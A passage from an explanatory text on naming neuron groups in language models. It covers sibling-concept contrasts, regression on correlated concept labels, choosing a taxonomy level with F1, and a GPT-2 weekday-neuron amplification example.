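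Labelling every passage for every concept is laborious, since 1,000 passages and 50 concepts require 50,000 labels. A taxonomy can supply some of them automatically, because every dog passage is also an animal passage, but it doesn't show which hospital passages mention a doctor. If two concepts almost always appear together, there may also be too few passages containing only one of them to make a comparison.

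### Contrasts between siblings

Siblings are concepts with the same parent, such as dogs and cats. Comparing dogs only with other animals shows whether a neuron group distinguishes dogs in particular. Comparing animals with everything else shows whether the group responds to the broader concept. The table assumes that a fifth of the animal passages are about dogs and that all three groups average 0.1 on non-animals.

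| Group | Mean on dogs | Mean on other animals | Animals ÷ everything else | Dogs ÷ other animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal group | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 | 1 |
| Dog group | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 6 |
| Mixed group | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

The two ratios together separate these groups much better than a single ratio for "dog". However, good sibling examples are harder to collect than random text, and the result depends on which siblings the researcher chooses. For example, a dog group that also responds weakly to wolves will score worse when compared with wolves than with parrots.

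An easier option is to report the ordinary ratio twice, with and without related concepts in the comparison. If the animal group's ratio were 6 with no other animals in the comparison and 1.1 with nine of them, readers would know not to call it a dog group. Someone still has to decide which concepts count as related, preferably before seeing the results.

### Regression on all the concepts at once

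With a full set of labels, a researcher can estimate the effect of every concept together:

activation = b₀ + b₁ × (mentions a doctor) + b₂ × (mentions a hospital) + …

Each label is 1 or 0. For the doctor group, b₀ is 0.1, b₁ is 0.9 and b₂ is 0, so the regression correctly assigns no effect to hospitals.

The coefficient estimates become unstable when the concepts are correlated. If two concepts' labels have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimate is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. This factor is 1.3 at r = 0.5, 5.3 at r = 0.9 and 50 at r = 0.99. If doctors and hospitals always appear together, no amount of such data can separate their coefficients, b₁ and b₂.

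A hierarchy of concepts can cause the same failure. If every animal passage is about exactly one of the listed species, the "animal" label equals the sum of the species labels, and the coefficients have no unique solution. The researcher can drop "animal" or add a penalty on large coefficients, but then the results partly reflect that choice. The formula also assumes that effects add up, which is wrong for a group that responds only when a doctor and a hospital appear together.

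### Choosing the level that fits

A researcher can score a group against concepts at every level of the hierarchy, not just "dog", and keep the best match. The result depends on the scoring method. Suppose 1,000 passages include 20 about dogs, 80 about other animals and 150 about plants. The animal group fires on all 100 animal passages and no others, with the same average activations as before.

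| Concept | Ratio | Difference of means | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 4.3 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Animal | 6.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Living thing | 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

"Animal" scores highest on all three measures, but the difference of means barely separates it from "dog". If animals were ten times rarer, the ratio for "dog" would rise to 5.8, while its F1 would still be 0.33. Ratios and differences barely penalize a name that is too narrow, because the examples it misses are a small part of all the other text.

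Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for this kind of weakness by randomly removing half of a concept's labels or adding extra ones. Either change should lower the score. Only five scores passed, including F1, the area under the precision–recall curve (which average precision estimates) and ordinary correlation. The difference of means and AUROC both failed. F1 or average precision is therefore better for picking a level, even if the researcher also reports a ratio.

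The final score should come from held-out data, as with any search for the best match. The taxonomy may also lack the right level.

### When the overlap is in the model

A low ratio against related concepts is not always a mistake. Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that" and amplified the neurons shared by their weekday groups, which raised the model's scores for all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0 logits (a logit is a token's score before the model converts it to a probability). Amplifying the neurons found only in the Monday group raised Monday's score by 2.0 logits and lowered the scores of the other six days. Each day's exclusive neurons raised that day's score, and 40 of the 42 effects on other days were negative.

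The model seems to build "Monday" from neurons for weekdays in general and neurons specific to Monday. A Monday group containing both kinds could easily have a low ratio against Tuesday, but it would be wrong to discard the group or to remove Tuesday from the comparison to improve the ratio. The two-level contrast would show both parts. The evidence for these parts is stronger than co-occurrence alone because changing the neurons changed the model's output, although it comes from a single prompt.

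Researchers can test whether an overlap comes from the model by checking if it persists when they change the list of concepts, the texts and the settings of the grouping algorithm. They also need texts in which each concept appears without the other. If a group responds both to hospital passages without doctors and to doctors outside hospitals, more accurate concept labels won't remove the overlap, and "medical care" is probably a better name for the group than "hospital" or "doctor".
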